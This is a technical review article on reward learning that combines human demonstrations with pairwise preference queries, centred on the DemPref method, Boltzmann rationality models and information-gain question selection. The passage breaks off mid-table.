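# Combining demonstrations with pairwise preference queries in reward learning

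## What demonstrations and comparisons each reveal about a reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from their behaviour or judgements, so no engineer has to write the goal as a formula. Hand-written goals have often gone wrong. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed on a highway and ended up driving in fast circles.

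Most of the work on robots uses two kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, such as driving a car or steering a robot's arm. In a preference query, the person watches two or more behaviours and picks the best. A query with two behaviours is called a comparison. Methods that use both kinds of evidence assume that demonstrations and comparisons fail in different ways, an assumption that takes some mathematics to evaluate.

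### Rewards as weighted features

A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a score, which the machine then tries to maximise. The behaviour in question is a trajectory, ξ, meaning one complete run as a sequence of states and actions. Scoring raw sequences directly would require a great deal of data, so many robotics studies describe a trajectory by a few features, which are measured properties of the run. In the driving simulator of Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the features are the car's distance from the lane centre, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance to other vehicles. If Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values and w the list of reward weights, which say how much each feature counts for or against a trajectory, the reward is

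R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Suppose a driver puts a weight of 0.5 on speed, −0.8 on closeness to other cars and −0.3 on drift from the lane centre. A brisk run with values of 3, 2 and 1 on these features scores 1.5 − 1.6 − 0.3 = −0.4. A calmer run with values of 2, 0.5 and 1 scores 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the driver prefers it despite liking speed.

The designer supplies the features, and the machine learns only their weights, w. If the designer leaves out a feature that matters, the machine can't recover it from any amount of evidence about w. Bıyık and colleagues also cap the length of w at 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of trajectories.

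The machine does not settle on one w straight away. It keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible weights, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(evidence | w)

The prior is the machine's belief about the reward weights w before the questions, and the posterior is its belief after them. The likelihood is a model of the person, giving the probability that someone with weights w would drive this way or give this answer. If that model is wrong, the machine draws wrong conclusions even from good data.

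### Two models of the person

The usual model of a demonstration is the Boltzmann model. It treats people as trying to maximise their reward and succeeding imperfectly:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)), with the sum over all trajectories ξ′

The rationality coefficient is β. When β = 0, the person picks a trajectory at random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best one. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations in this or a similar way is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

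The sum in the denominator covers everything the person could have done, and much of what a demonstration reveals depends on those alternatives. Driving at 50 on an open road is evidence of a taste for moderate speed, but not if the car can go no faster. The sum is very hard to compute because real motions form a continuum. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replace it with a sum over a finite sample of trajectories. Palan and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues omit the denominator and write the belief after a demonstration as proportional to exp(β w·Φ(ξ)). This is easy to compute and favours weights that point the same way as the demonstrated features, but it loses the contrast with what else the person might have done.

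Even when the sum is computed exactly, the Boltzmann model is known to mispredict choices among similar options, because it treats each one as a separate alternative. Bobu and colleagues asked online participants to choose a route around an obstacle in the middle of a small grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, nearly identical to the first. The model predicts that the share going left falls to 23%, but 41% went left. A robot that uses this model to interpret demonstrations will therefore misjudge people wherever many of the possible motions are similar.

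The defect follows from the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that the Boltzmann model is the only one that satisfies this assumption together with some others. The paper accepts that the assumption fails when options are similar, but the model is still the default.

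A comparison avoids the awkward sum, because only two trajectories are on offer. The Boltzmann formula then shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B))))

Of the two runs' features, only the difference affects the predicted choice. For the driver above, the calmer run's reward is 0.7 higher, so with β = 1 the model gives a 67% chance that the driver picks it. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to this driver's cautious weights and to those of a keener driver, which are 0.8 on speed, −0.2 on closeness and −0.3 on drift. The keener driver would pick the calmer run with probability 38%. If the person picks the calmer run, the probability of the cautious weights rises from 50% to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.38), or about 64%. With β = 5, the same answer would raise it to 93%.

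β determines how much the machine learns, and it is hard to know. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as treating it as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. A small pilot by Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, suggests that one number is not enough. They estimated β from real answers about driving and got 1.6 for plain comparisons, but 5.65 when they also asked which feature had decided the choice. They attribute the difference partly to the second method's choice of pairs that differed in only a few features, which people find easier to judge. Reliability therefore depends on the question as well as the person. β and w also appear in the formulas only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, and researchers have to fix the scale by assumption.

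### What is wrong with demonstrations

A single demonstration gives a value for every feature. For example, one merge onto a highway shows how fast the person drives, how much room they leave and how closely they keep to the lane. This breadth is the main advantage of demonstrations, but it depends on whether the person can produce the trajectory they have in mind.

People often cannot demonstrate a task well with a robot arm. Palan and colleagues observe that the interfaces are noisy and that many have fewer controls than the arm has degrees of freedom. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues note in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* that aggressive driving manoeuvres are also hard to demonstrate. Demonstrations may also cover too few situations. IRL works best with demonstrations from varied environments, but setting up many physical environments takes time and money. A reward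 that fits five demonstrations of reaching around one obstacle may be wrong when the obstacle is somewhere else.

Practice and better joysticks would reduce clumsiness, but they would not help if people act in ways they do not want a machine to copy. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do. Fifteen students drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals along a 9.6-mile track containing 14 driving tasks. They later returned as passengers in a simulated autonomous car, which performed each of four test tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell participants that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the steering so that participants would not recognise it. After each task, participants rated every style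 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. A defensiveness score, averaged from measures such as following distance and speed in turns, put all the styles on one scale.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles were more defensive than the participants' driving (p = 0.012). The participants were unaware of this difference. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and the defensiveness of the believed and preferred styles correlated at 0.86. But 46% to 67% misidentified their own style, and the correlation between believed and actual style was only 0.40.

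The sample is small, and the statistical test treats about sixty ratings from 15 people as independent. The effect was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Still, a later study had a similar result. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) put 42 people in a simulator with a motion system, of whom 32 finished, and secretly recorded their steering on a rural road. Riding as passengers, the participants rated a passive style 8.4 out of 10 for comfort and a replay of their own steering 7.1, and they trusted the passive style more. A raw replay also repeats the driver's slips, so some of that gap may be dislike of wobbling.

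Both studies treat the passenger's rating as correct and the demonstrated drive as mistaken. That seems right for a car in which the owner will be a passenger. If so, IRL has a serious problem, because more demonstrations would increase its confidence in the wrong weights.

### What is wrong with comparisons

Comparisons avoid both difficulties. Choosing between two trajectories takes no skill at the controls, and the person judges the robot's behaviour from the same position in which they will later experience it. But each answer has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Picking out one of a thousand candidate weight vectors therefore takes at least ten answers, even from someone who never makes a mistake. A demonstration can carry far more information, because the person selects one trajectory from an enormous number.

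Real answers usually provide well under one bit of information. In the worked example, the choice of the calmer run moved the belief from 50% to 64%, removing less than a tenth of a bit of uncertainty. An answer provides a full bit only if the machine cannot guess it and the person has no doubt about it. Bıyık and colleagues give an example of a question that meets only the first condition. A car that knows its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 mph could halve the range by asking about 24.9 against 25.1 mph. No passenger could tell the two speeds apart, so the reply would be close to random.

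Each answer also concerns only the two trajectories shown. According to Palan and colleagues, methods that use only comparisons are slow to find the rough region containing the true weights, but work quickly and accurately once they reach it.

### What neither can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what stays unknown about a reward even with unlimited demonstrations and comparisons and an exactly correct model of the person. It allows any reward function that depends on a state, an action and the next state.

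Demonstrations and comparisons share an ambiguity called potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns every state s an arbitrary number h(s) and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. This gives a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for −h at the starting state, so the difference in score between two trajectories with the same start doesn't change. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons can therefore reveal which h, if any, is in the true reward.

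| Evidence, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations that follow the Boltzmann model | Potential shaping; shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep its average; rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping with the same h at every starting state; rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
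| Comparisons of whole trajectories, without errors | At least all that comparisons with errors leave open, and also the overall scale of the reward |

Comparisons from a person who makes mistakes are more informative about the reward than comparisons from one who does not. Under the Boltzmann model, errors become rarer as the difference in reward grows, so the error rate measures the size of that difference, while flawless answers show only how the options rank. Measuring the difference this way requires knowing β and errors that follow the model exactly, and it would be unwise to count on either.

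Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine will act in the environment where it learned, since the remaining candidate rewards recommend the same best behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random, because they reveal only the order of the trajectories, and a machine that must weigh risks also needs to know how much better one is than another. The ambiguity is a bigger problem in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the same actions lead to different outcomes there, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can have any average value for the affected actions. Limiting the reward to a few feature weights reduces the ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. A feature that has the same value in every available trajectory, such as the wetness of the road on a dry day, cancels out of both the Boltzmann and the Bradley–Terry formulas, so its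 weight stays unknown.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources narrows the possible rewards further than either source alone whenever each settles something the other leaves open. They add that most sources leave similar things open within one environment. As the table shows, Boltzmann demonstrations leave open everything that comparisons with Boltzmann errors leave open. With endless comparisons and a correct model of the person, demonstrations would therefore add nothing. The reasons for using both must be that people answer perhaps a few dozen questions and that the models of them are wrong.

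### The need for bad examples

Demonstrations also rarely show failure, because people demonstrate success. This matters most when the reward is computed by a reward model, a neural network trained to output the reward, rather than defined by a short list of weights. In the Boltzmann model, the denominator supplies the missing contrast by counting every other trajectory as one the person passed over. A network has to get that contrast from data, and robot datasets contain few failures.

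Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, argue that this makes current reward models give rewards that are too high. They tested three models that cover the main approaches: one trained on expert runs and artificially spoiled copies of them, one that prompts GPT-5 to score video frames, and one fine-tuned to predict progress on a task. They measured how often each model ranked two real robot runs in the same order as a human evaluator. The rankings matched 72% to 77% of the time for picking and placing objects and 52% to 62% of the time for tool use, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, a robot told to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocks the lid into the bowl, and all three models give it high rewards.

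They then added examples of failure to the GPT-5 model's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on the simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failed runs raised it by about 10% even on the hardest. To get these scores, they had the model score pairs of runs several times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human's preference between the two runs, so the largest gain came from using failures and comparisons together. This evidence is only suggestive, since it concerns one model and the examples came from the same benchmark as the test.

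Another possible diagnosis is that the models lack touch and force sensing, though Tian and colleagues reply that people judge the same runs well without either. A model that knew when it was unsure might also be enough, without anyone having to collect failures. They answer that nobody can calibrate false alarms of success using successes alone, which seems to me hard to rebut as long as failures stay out of the data. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) agrees that reward models still learn mostly from successful demonstrations and synthetic failures. It also reports that a model trained on real failures and recoveries noticed lost progress better than comparable models did, but still missed most cases in which a robot undid something it had already achieved.

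A comparison supplies some of the missing material as a matter of course, because every answer names a loser.

### Why the two might repair each other

Bıyık and colleagues propose a division of labour in which demonstrations give a rough picture of the whole reward and preference queries settle the details. In Bayesian terms the combination is simple:

P(w | all evidence) ∝ P(w) × P(demonstration | w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

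A demonstration rules out most of the possible reward weights at once, which would otherwise take many comparisons because each answer gives only one bit. The answers then correct errors in the demonstration, which can come from clumsy control or from habits the person would not want copied. The demonstration should also make active querying, in which the machine picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative, more efficient, since the machine no longer has to ask about weights that the demonstration has made implausible.

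The same formula shows how the plan could fail. Suppose a misleading demonstration, interpreted with too high a β, leaves the machine with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the wrong driver in the earlier example. At β = 1 for the answers, it takes about eight replies like the one described there to return to even odds, where a machine with no demonstration would have started. The hypothesis is that demonstrations reduce the number of questions needed when they are roughly right and the β assigned to them is not too high, but increase it when their errors exceed some level.

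## DemPref: one demonstration before the questions, in driving and robot-arm tests

Palan and colleagues presented DemPref at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in June 2019. A person demonstrates a task once or a few times, the machine turns the demonstrations into a prior over reward weights, and preference queries then refine that prior. Palan and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many queries a demonstration can replace, and a user study to compare DemPref with learning from demonstrations alone. However, their formula for the prior omits a term that can reverse the meaning of a demonstration.

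### From demonstrations to a prior

At the start, the machine treats all weight vectors of length 1 or less as equally likely. After n demonstrations, its belief is

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ exp(β w · (Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξₙ)))

Since only the sum of the features matters, three identical demonstrations at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.3. Adding demonstrations and raising β both make the machine more confident.

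Palan and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for answers, with minimal tuning. In their model, a person's answers are therefore fifty times as sensitive to reward as their demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues, whose later article repeats several of the experiments, use 0.02 and, in effect, 1. The ratio is the same, so the two settings may describe the same model with the features in different units. DemPref has a separate β for each kind of feedback, but both values are assumed. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) recommends estimating β from real data for each kind of feedback, and reports that this significantly improves reward learning in simulations and with real people.

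The scale of the features matters as much as β. If a demonstration's feature vector has magnitude 1, then at β = 0.1 the most favoured weight vector is only 1.22 times as likely as its exact opposite, so the demonstration provides almost no information about the weights. If the magnitude is 20, the ratio is 55.

In the second stage, the person answers comparisons. Palan and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry formula with an approximation from earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues. It gives an answer probability 1 if the weights favour it, and exp(−gap in reward) if they don't. In the earlier example of the cautious and keen drivers, choosing the calmer run raises the probability of the cautious weights to 62% under the approximation, compared with 64% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

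The machine picks its questions by volume removal, which favors pairs where each answer has a predicted probability close to one half. In this basic version, the demonstration affects the questions only through the prior.

### The sum missing from the prior

The missing term is the Boltzmann model's denominator, the sum over every trajectory the person could have chosen. Bayes' rule lets the machine ignore any factor that is the same for every w. For a fixed w, the sum is the same for every trajectory, but it changes with w, so dropping it changes the belief about w.

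Suppose a robot's reward has one feature, the robot's distance from a person. The robot can follow three trajectories, at distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, and the person demonstrates the one at 0.2. The weight w is +1 if the person likes distance and −1 if they dislike it. Both values are equally likely at first, and β = 1. Choosing the closest trajectory is evidence that the person dislikes distance.

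The short formula gives the opposite result. It assigns e^0.2 = 1.22 to "likes distance" and e^−0.2 = 0.82 to "dislikes distance", so the probability of "likes distance" is 1.22 / (1.22 + 0.82) = 0.60. With the sum included, someone who likes distance would choose the closest trajectory with probability 0.122, and someone who dislikes it would choose it with probability 0.606. The probability of "dislikes distance" is then 0.606 / (0.606 + 0.122) = 0.83.

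More demonstrations make the error worse. After three identical ones, the short formula gives "likes distance" a probability of 0.77, while the full formula gives "dislikes distance" 0.99. The short formula also depends on where the designer puts the zero of the scale. If the designer adds 10 to all three distances, the short formula gives "likes distance" a probability close to 1, although nothing about the choice has changed. The results of the full formula and the Bradley–Terry formula stay the same.

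The repair is to centre the features, which means subtracting from each its average over the available trajectories. When β is small, the logarithm of the missing sum is roughly a constant plus β w·Φ̄, where Φ̄ is the list of averages. Putting this term back gives

P(w | ξ) ∝ exp(β w · (Φ(ξ) − Φ̄))

The belief now shifts towards features on which the demonstration scores above average and away from those on which it scores below. In the example, the centred distances are −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the centred formula gives "dislikes distance" a probability of 0.83. This matches the full formula exactly because the distances are symmetric around their average. With asymmetric distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, the centred formula gives 0.77 and the full one 0.78.

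With either repair, the designer still has to decide which alternatives to include. If the designer lists five near-copies of the closest trajectory instead of one, the full formula's value falls from 0.83 to 0.68. Bobu and colleagues found this weakness in how the Boltzmann model treats similar options, and it also affects the average used for centring.

Palan and colleagues do not say whether their code centres the features. Their Fetch robot-arm task shows what could go wrong without centring. Its features are the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from an obstacle, and the true weights are −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9. Raw distances and heights are never negative, so without centring the short formula can only push all three weights upwards. A hypothetical demonstration that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 would shift the prior towards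 a direction whose cosine with the true weights is 0.57. That is much better than no information, but the first two weights would have the wrong sign.

The printed feature descriptions are also an unreliable guide to the code. If the features were computed exactly as described, the driving weights would reward drifting from the lane centre and getting close to other cars, so the code presumably transforms some of the features first.

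Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh's *APReL* (2021) made the two-stage method available as a software library in which demonstrations are an optional first step. The *Example* page of its documentation subtracts each feature's mean over random trajectories and divides by its standard deviation, with a note that this isn't necessary but may speed up learning. Subtracting the mean makes no difference in that example, because it uses only comparisons, which depend only on differences between trajectories. With a demonstration prior that omits the sum, subtracting the mean can determine the direction of the evidence.

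### Questions saved in simulation

Palan and colleagues measure learning with the alignment metric:

m = average of (w · w_true) / (|w| |w_true|), over weights w drawn from the belief

Each term is the cosine of the angle between a candidate weight vector and the true one. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A uniform belief scores 0. The metric rises when the belief moves towards the true direction or narrows around it.

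The first experiment used the driving simulator, the Fetch task and Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land on a pad. For each task, the researchers chose one set of true weights that seemed reasonable to them. A planner produced the demonstrations by searching for the trajectory with the highest true reward, and a simulated person answered the questions. The researchers gave the machine zero, one or three demonstrations at the start and ran each version eight times.

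With one demonstration and 10 questions, the machine reached the same alignment as it did without a demonstration after 30 questions in driving, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 on Fetch, so the demonstration replaced 20, 25 and 10 questions, respectively.

Two of these figures, 30 and 35 questions, exceed the stated run length of 25. Bıyık and colleagues repeat the run length and the figures without explaining the mismatch. The runs may have been longer than stated, or the researchers may have extended the curves. Either way, the machine without a demonstration had not caught up by question 25, so the saving in driving and Lunar Lander was more than 15 questions. The Fetch figure is within the stated run length.

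The conditions were also favourable. The demonstration came from a planner, so it had none of the errors people make with a joystick and no habits that a person would not want copied. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the simulated person's answers followed the standard choice model, so their errors were of the kind the learning algorithm assumes. Eight repetitions with one set of weights measure how much the result varies by chance, but they do not test whether it would hold for a person with other preferences. This is a concern because the prior may favour positive weights whatever the person wants.

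Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. They helped in Lunar Lander, but in driving they helped only during the first 10 questions. On Fetch, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to demonstration quality, because good demonstrations are harder to produce on Fetch and several poor ones concentrate the prior in the wrong place. In this experiment, a planner rather than a person produced the demonstrations, so the poor quality would have to come from the planner.

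The missing sum is another possible explanation. If the code did not centre the features, each extra demonstration would pull the belief further towards the same slightly wrong direction. One demonstration would help because that direction is better than no information, but three would concentrate the belief too tightly around it. The published results can't separate the two explanations, but rerunning the experiment with centred features would.

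### Ranking queries

A person who picks the best of three trajectories reveals nothing about how the other two compare. Palan and colleagues therefore also tested ranking queries, which ask for the full order. They model the answer with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all the options by the Boltzmann formula, then the best of those left, and so on:

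P(A, then B, then C) = e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B)) + e^(βR(C))) × e^(βR(B)) / (e^(βR(B)) + e^(βR(C)))

For the cautious driver, the calmer run had a reward of 0.3 and the brisk run −0.4. If a third run has a reward of −1 and β = 1, the driver ranks the calmer run first with probability 0.57, then prefers the brisk run to the third with probability 0.65. The driver therefore gives the full correct order with probability 0.37. The model accounts for the fact that a noisy person will often get part of a ranking wrong.

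The researchers compared rankings with best-of-several choices in driving and Lunar Lander, using three or five options and no demonstrations. Rankings led to significantly faster learning in every case, and ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. This is plausible because three options can be ranked in six ways, so each answer gives at most 2.6 bits, while a choice among five gives at most 2.3 bits. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, which gives up to 6.9 bits.

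These gains are per question, and a ranking takes more work than a choice. Sorting five trajectories can require seven or more pairwise judgements, and the person has to remember all five. The simulated person had no such extra work, and the later user study used no rankings. Rankings reduce how many questions the machine has to compute, which was a serious bottleneck in DemPref, but it is unknown whether they reduce the person's total effort.

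### Iterated correction

Volume removal requires a search over possible robot motions, and the search can stop at a pair that is only better than its close neighbours. On a complex robot, both trajectories may be so bad that choosing between them means little. Palan and colleagues' remedy is iterated correction, which keeps the demonstration as one of the options:

1. The machine generates two new trajectories and shows them together with the demonstration.
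2. The person ranks all three, and the machine updates its belief.
3. The trajectory in first place takes the demonstration's place in the next question.

Every question then includes at least one trajectory that the person produced or has already judged the best available. If there are several demonstrations, the machine stores them all, draws one at random for each question, and replaces it with the trajectory the person chooses.

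To test whether demonstration quality matters, the researchers generated 100 demonstrations and kept the best and the worst by the alignment metric. They then ran DemPref starting from each, with and without iterated correction.

| Task | Starting demonstration | Questions needed without iterated correction to match 10 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Worst of 100 | Far more than 25 |
| Driving | Best of 100 | About 20 |
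| Lunar Lander | Worst of 100 | About 20 |
| Lunar Lander | Best of 100 | About 15 (not statistically significant) |

Iterated correction helped more after a bad demonstration. Palan and colleagues explain that volume removal searches for trajectories that differ from one another. Any improvement on a very good demonstration will closely resemble it, so the search is unlikely to propose one, whereas a bad demonstration is easy to improve on.

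The comparison may overstate the benefit of keeping the demonstration because, as the paper describes the methods, users choose between two trajectories in the standard version but rank three in iterated correction. The second experiment showed that rankings speed up learning, and the extra information in each answer would help more when the prior is bad. A fair control would have users rank three newly generated trajectories.

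"Worst" here describes the belief a demonstration produces, which is what the alignment metric grades. With the short formula, even a well-driven demonstration could produce a bad belief. Iterated correction supplies better evidence against the prior but doesn't change it, whereas later methods try to find and repair a misleading prior directly.

### What alignment leaves out

All the simulation results count questions until the machine reaches a certain alignment, but alignment is only loosely related to how the robot behaves, which is what people care about. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show this with a robot that moves through a plane in smooth curves. The user gives equal weight, 0.5 each, to a short path and a gentle one. Two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98. On one route, the robot loses more than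 six times as much reward with the second estimate as with the first. On another, only the second estimate leads to an optimal path.

The reason is that a planner's motion does not change in proportion to the weights. A robot going around an obstacle may take the same path for a wide range of weights, then switch to the other side after a tiny change. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any alignment below 1, the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large.

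They also tested how well alignment predicts reward in three tasks, including the driving simulator used for DemPref. They drew 100 random weight vectors, treated some as users and all as estimates, and calculated how much reward each user would get from a robot that followed each estimate. In driving, the correlation between alignment and reward averaged 0.45 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96, depending on the user and the traffic situation. This figure doesn't translate directly to DemPref, whose estimates are learned over 20 questions rather than drawn at random, but it does make the exact number of questions saved hard to interpret.

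Alignment can also understate how well the learned weights work. In the APReL example, a person answers 10 questions about a car that has to climb a hill, always trying to favour the run that gets furthest. The learned weights are −0.28 on the lowest position, 0.73 on the highest and 0.62 on average speed. If the person cares only about the highest position, the alignment is 0.73. A car trained on these weights still reaches the top, because the other two weights reward backing up and gathering speed, which it must do to get there.

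Another measure is relative reward, which is the true reward of the robot's behaviour divided by the best achievable reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) uses it alongside alignment because imperfect weights can still produce the best behaviour. But relative reward applies only to the situations in which it is measured. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's driving test, the correlation between relative reward in one situation and in another averaged only 0.48. They suggest testing in several situations, perhaps chosen to be difficult.

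Both measures require the true weights, which nobody has for a real person. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a person's preferences over behaviours with those the reward function implies. DemPref's designers asked people to judge the robot, which is more direct.

### The user study

Fifteen people, six of whom had experience in robotics, trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They steered the gripper with a keyboard. Each person used Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons but no iterated correction. The researchers varied which system came first.

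The researchers then used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a robot on each learned reward, and ran each robot three times in an altered setting. Participants rated the behaviour and chose between the systems. They preferred DemPref both for task performance and as the system they would use again (p = 0.0201 for each). If these were plain choices between two systems, that p-value corresponds to 12 of the 15 people choosing DemPref. An exact binomial test on the same split gives p = 0.035. This is decent evidence from a small group, but the Stanford AI Lab's blog post about the study overstates it with the word "overwhelmingly".

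The robots trained by IRL did surprisingly badly, and many never tried to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that in several cases IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one test setting the obstacle was closer than in training, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for approaching the goal. They blame clumsy demonstrations and too little variety in the training settings.

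A prior without the sum could produce the same failure. With raw distances, it would reward distance from the obstacle and fail to penalise distance from the goal, and five demonstrations would strengthen the error. However, the researchers chose five demonstrations because a simulated learner then reached about the same alignment as with one demonstration and 15 questions, which counts against this explanation. That result is hard to reconcile with the finding that three demonstrations did worse than one on Fetch. If the sum was missing and the features were not centred, the study compared DemPref with a weakened form of IRL.

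A larger gap in the design is that no group answered comparison questions without also giving a demonstration. The study supports the claim that one demonstration and 15 questions work better than five demonstrations, but it can't show that the one demonstration helped, or that it reduced the number of questions real people had to answer. Only the simulations provide evidence of that reduction.

Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly between DemPref and IRL either (p = 0.297), even though many participants struggled with the keyboard. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions involved some 11 minutes of waiting. It could not prepare them in advance because each depended on the previous answers. One participant said IRL had taken less time overall, and another found the questions hard to understand. The number of questions therefore understates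 the time and effort DemPref requires, at least with this way of generating them.

### Driving with real people

The driving results for DemPref come from a simulated driver. Bıyık and colleagues later had 15 people answer questions in the same driving simulator to compare two ways of choosing questions. They describe no demonstrations in that part of their study, so it does not test DemPref's two-stage method.

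Newer work on personalised driving has used either demonstrations or comparisons. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive through 20 simulated scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals. Their system learns each person's style from the recordings and a questionnaire, and doesn't use comparisons to correct it. In user studies, people could recognise each driver's style in the system's driving. Matching how a person drives is a different goal from driving the way they would like to be driven. In the study by Basu, Yang and colleagues, people usually preferred a more defensive style than their own.

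*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns from comparisons, but the answers come from a scoring rule to save human labour. The rule rates a manoeuvre as more aggressive if the car is faster, uses more throttle or, in traffic, drives closer to others and further from its lane. The passenger then sets the preferred level of aggressiveness with a slider. This takes almost no effort, but the system learns the designers' idea of aggressive driving, which the passenger can't change.

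## Choosing the next question by information gain, and why demonstrations come first

DemPref chose its questions by volume removal, and one participant in its user study found them hard to understand. Bıyık and colleagues, including DemPref's four designers, showed conclusively that volume removal itself is at fault. They replaced it with information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. They also argued that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks any questions. Their proof of this has a gap, but that order did slightly better in simulation.

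### Why volume removal favours useless questions

When an answer q arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each w by P(q | w). These factors are at most 1, so the belief's total shrinks until the machine rescales it. This shrinkage is the "volume" that the answer removes. An answer with predicted probability P(q) leaves a total of P(q) and removes 1 − P(q), so the average over the possible answers is

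volume removed = Σ P(q) × (1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

For a comparison, the highest possible value is 0.5, and every question whose two answers are equally likely reaches it. An answer can be unpredictable because the machine hasn't learned what the person wants or because the person can't tell which option is better, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

A pair of identical trajectories is the worst case. People can only pick at random, whatever their reward weights, so the pair scores 0.5, the highest score any pair can get, even though the answer reveals nothing about those weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that a question with K options can score at most 1 − 1/K, and that K copies of one trajectory reach that limit.

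DemPref still learned well with this rule. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the imperfect search for the best pair, which can stop at a pair more informative than the one that scores highest under the rule. A more thorough search could therefore have made DemPref's questions worse.

### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Information gain uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The gain from a question is the entropy of the belief now, minus its average entropy after the answer:

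gain = H(w) − average of H(w | q)

This is awkward to compute, because w can take a continuum of values. However, an answer reveals exactly as much about w as w reveals about the answer. Both amounts equal H(w) + H(q) − H(w, q), where the last term is the entropy of the pair. The gain is therefore also

gain = H(q) − average of H(q | w)

The first term is the machine's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the machine knew their reward weights. A good question has a high first term and a low second term. To estimate both, the machine draws sample weights from its belief and calculates the probability of each answer under each sample. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

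Suppose a passenger's reward takes one of four equally likely forms, which combine fast or slow driving with a wide or narrow gap to other cars. The robot can ask about speed or about the gap, and the passenger answers correctly 90% of the time. Both answers to the speed question are equally likely, so the robot has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Even if it knew the reward, the passenger's 10% error rate would leave 0.469 bits of that uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 0.531 bits. The gap question has the same expected gain.

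A demonstration then raises the probability of "wide gap" to 0.9. The robot expects the answer "wide" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which has an entropy of 0.680 bits. The gap question is now worth 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. The demonstration gave no information about speed, so the speed question is still worth 0.531 bits and the robot asks it next.

| Question after the demonstration | Predicted split of answers | Volume removal | Information gain |
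|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow? | 50–50 | 0.500 | 0.531 bits |
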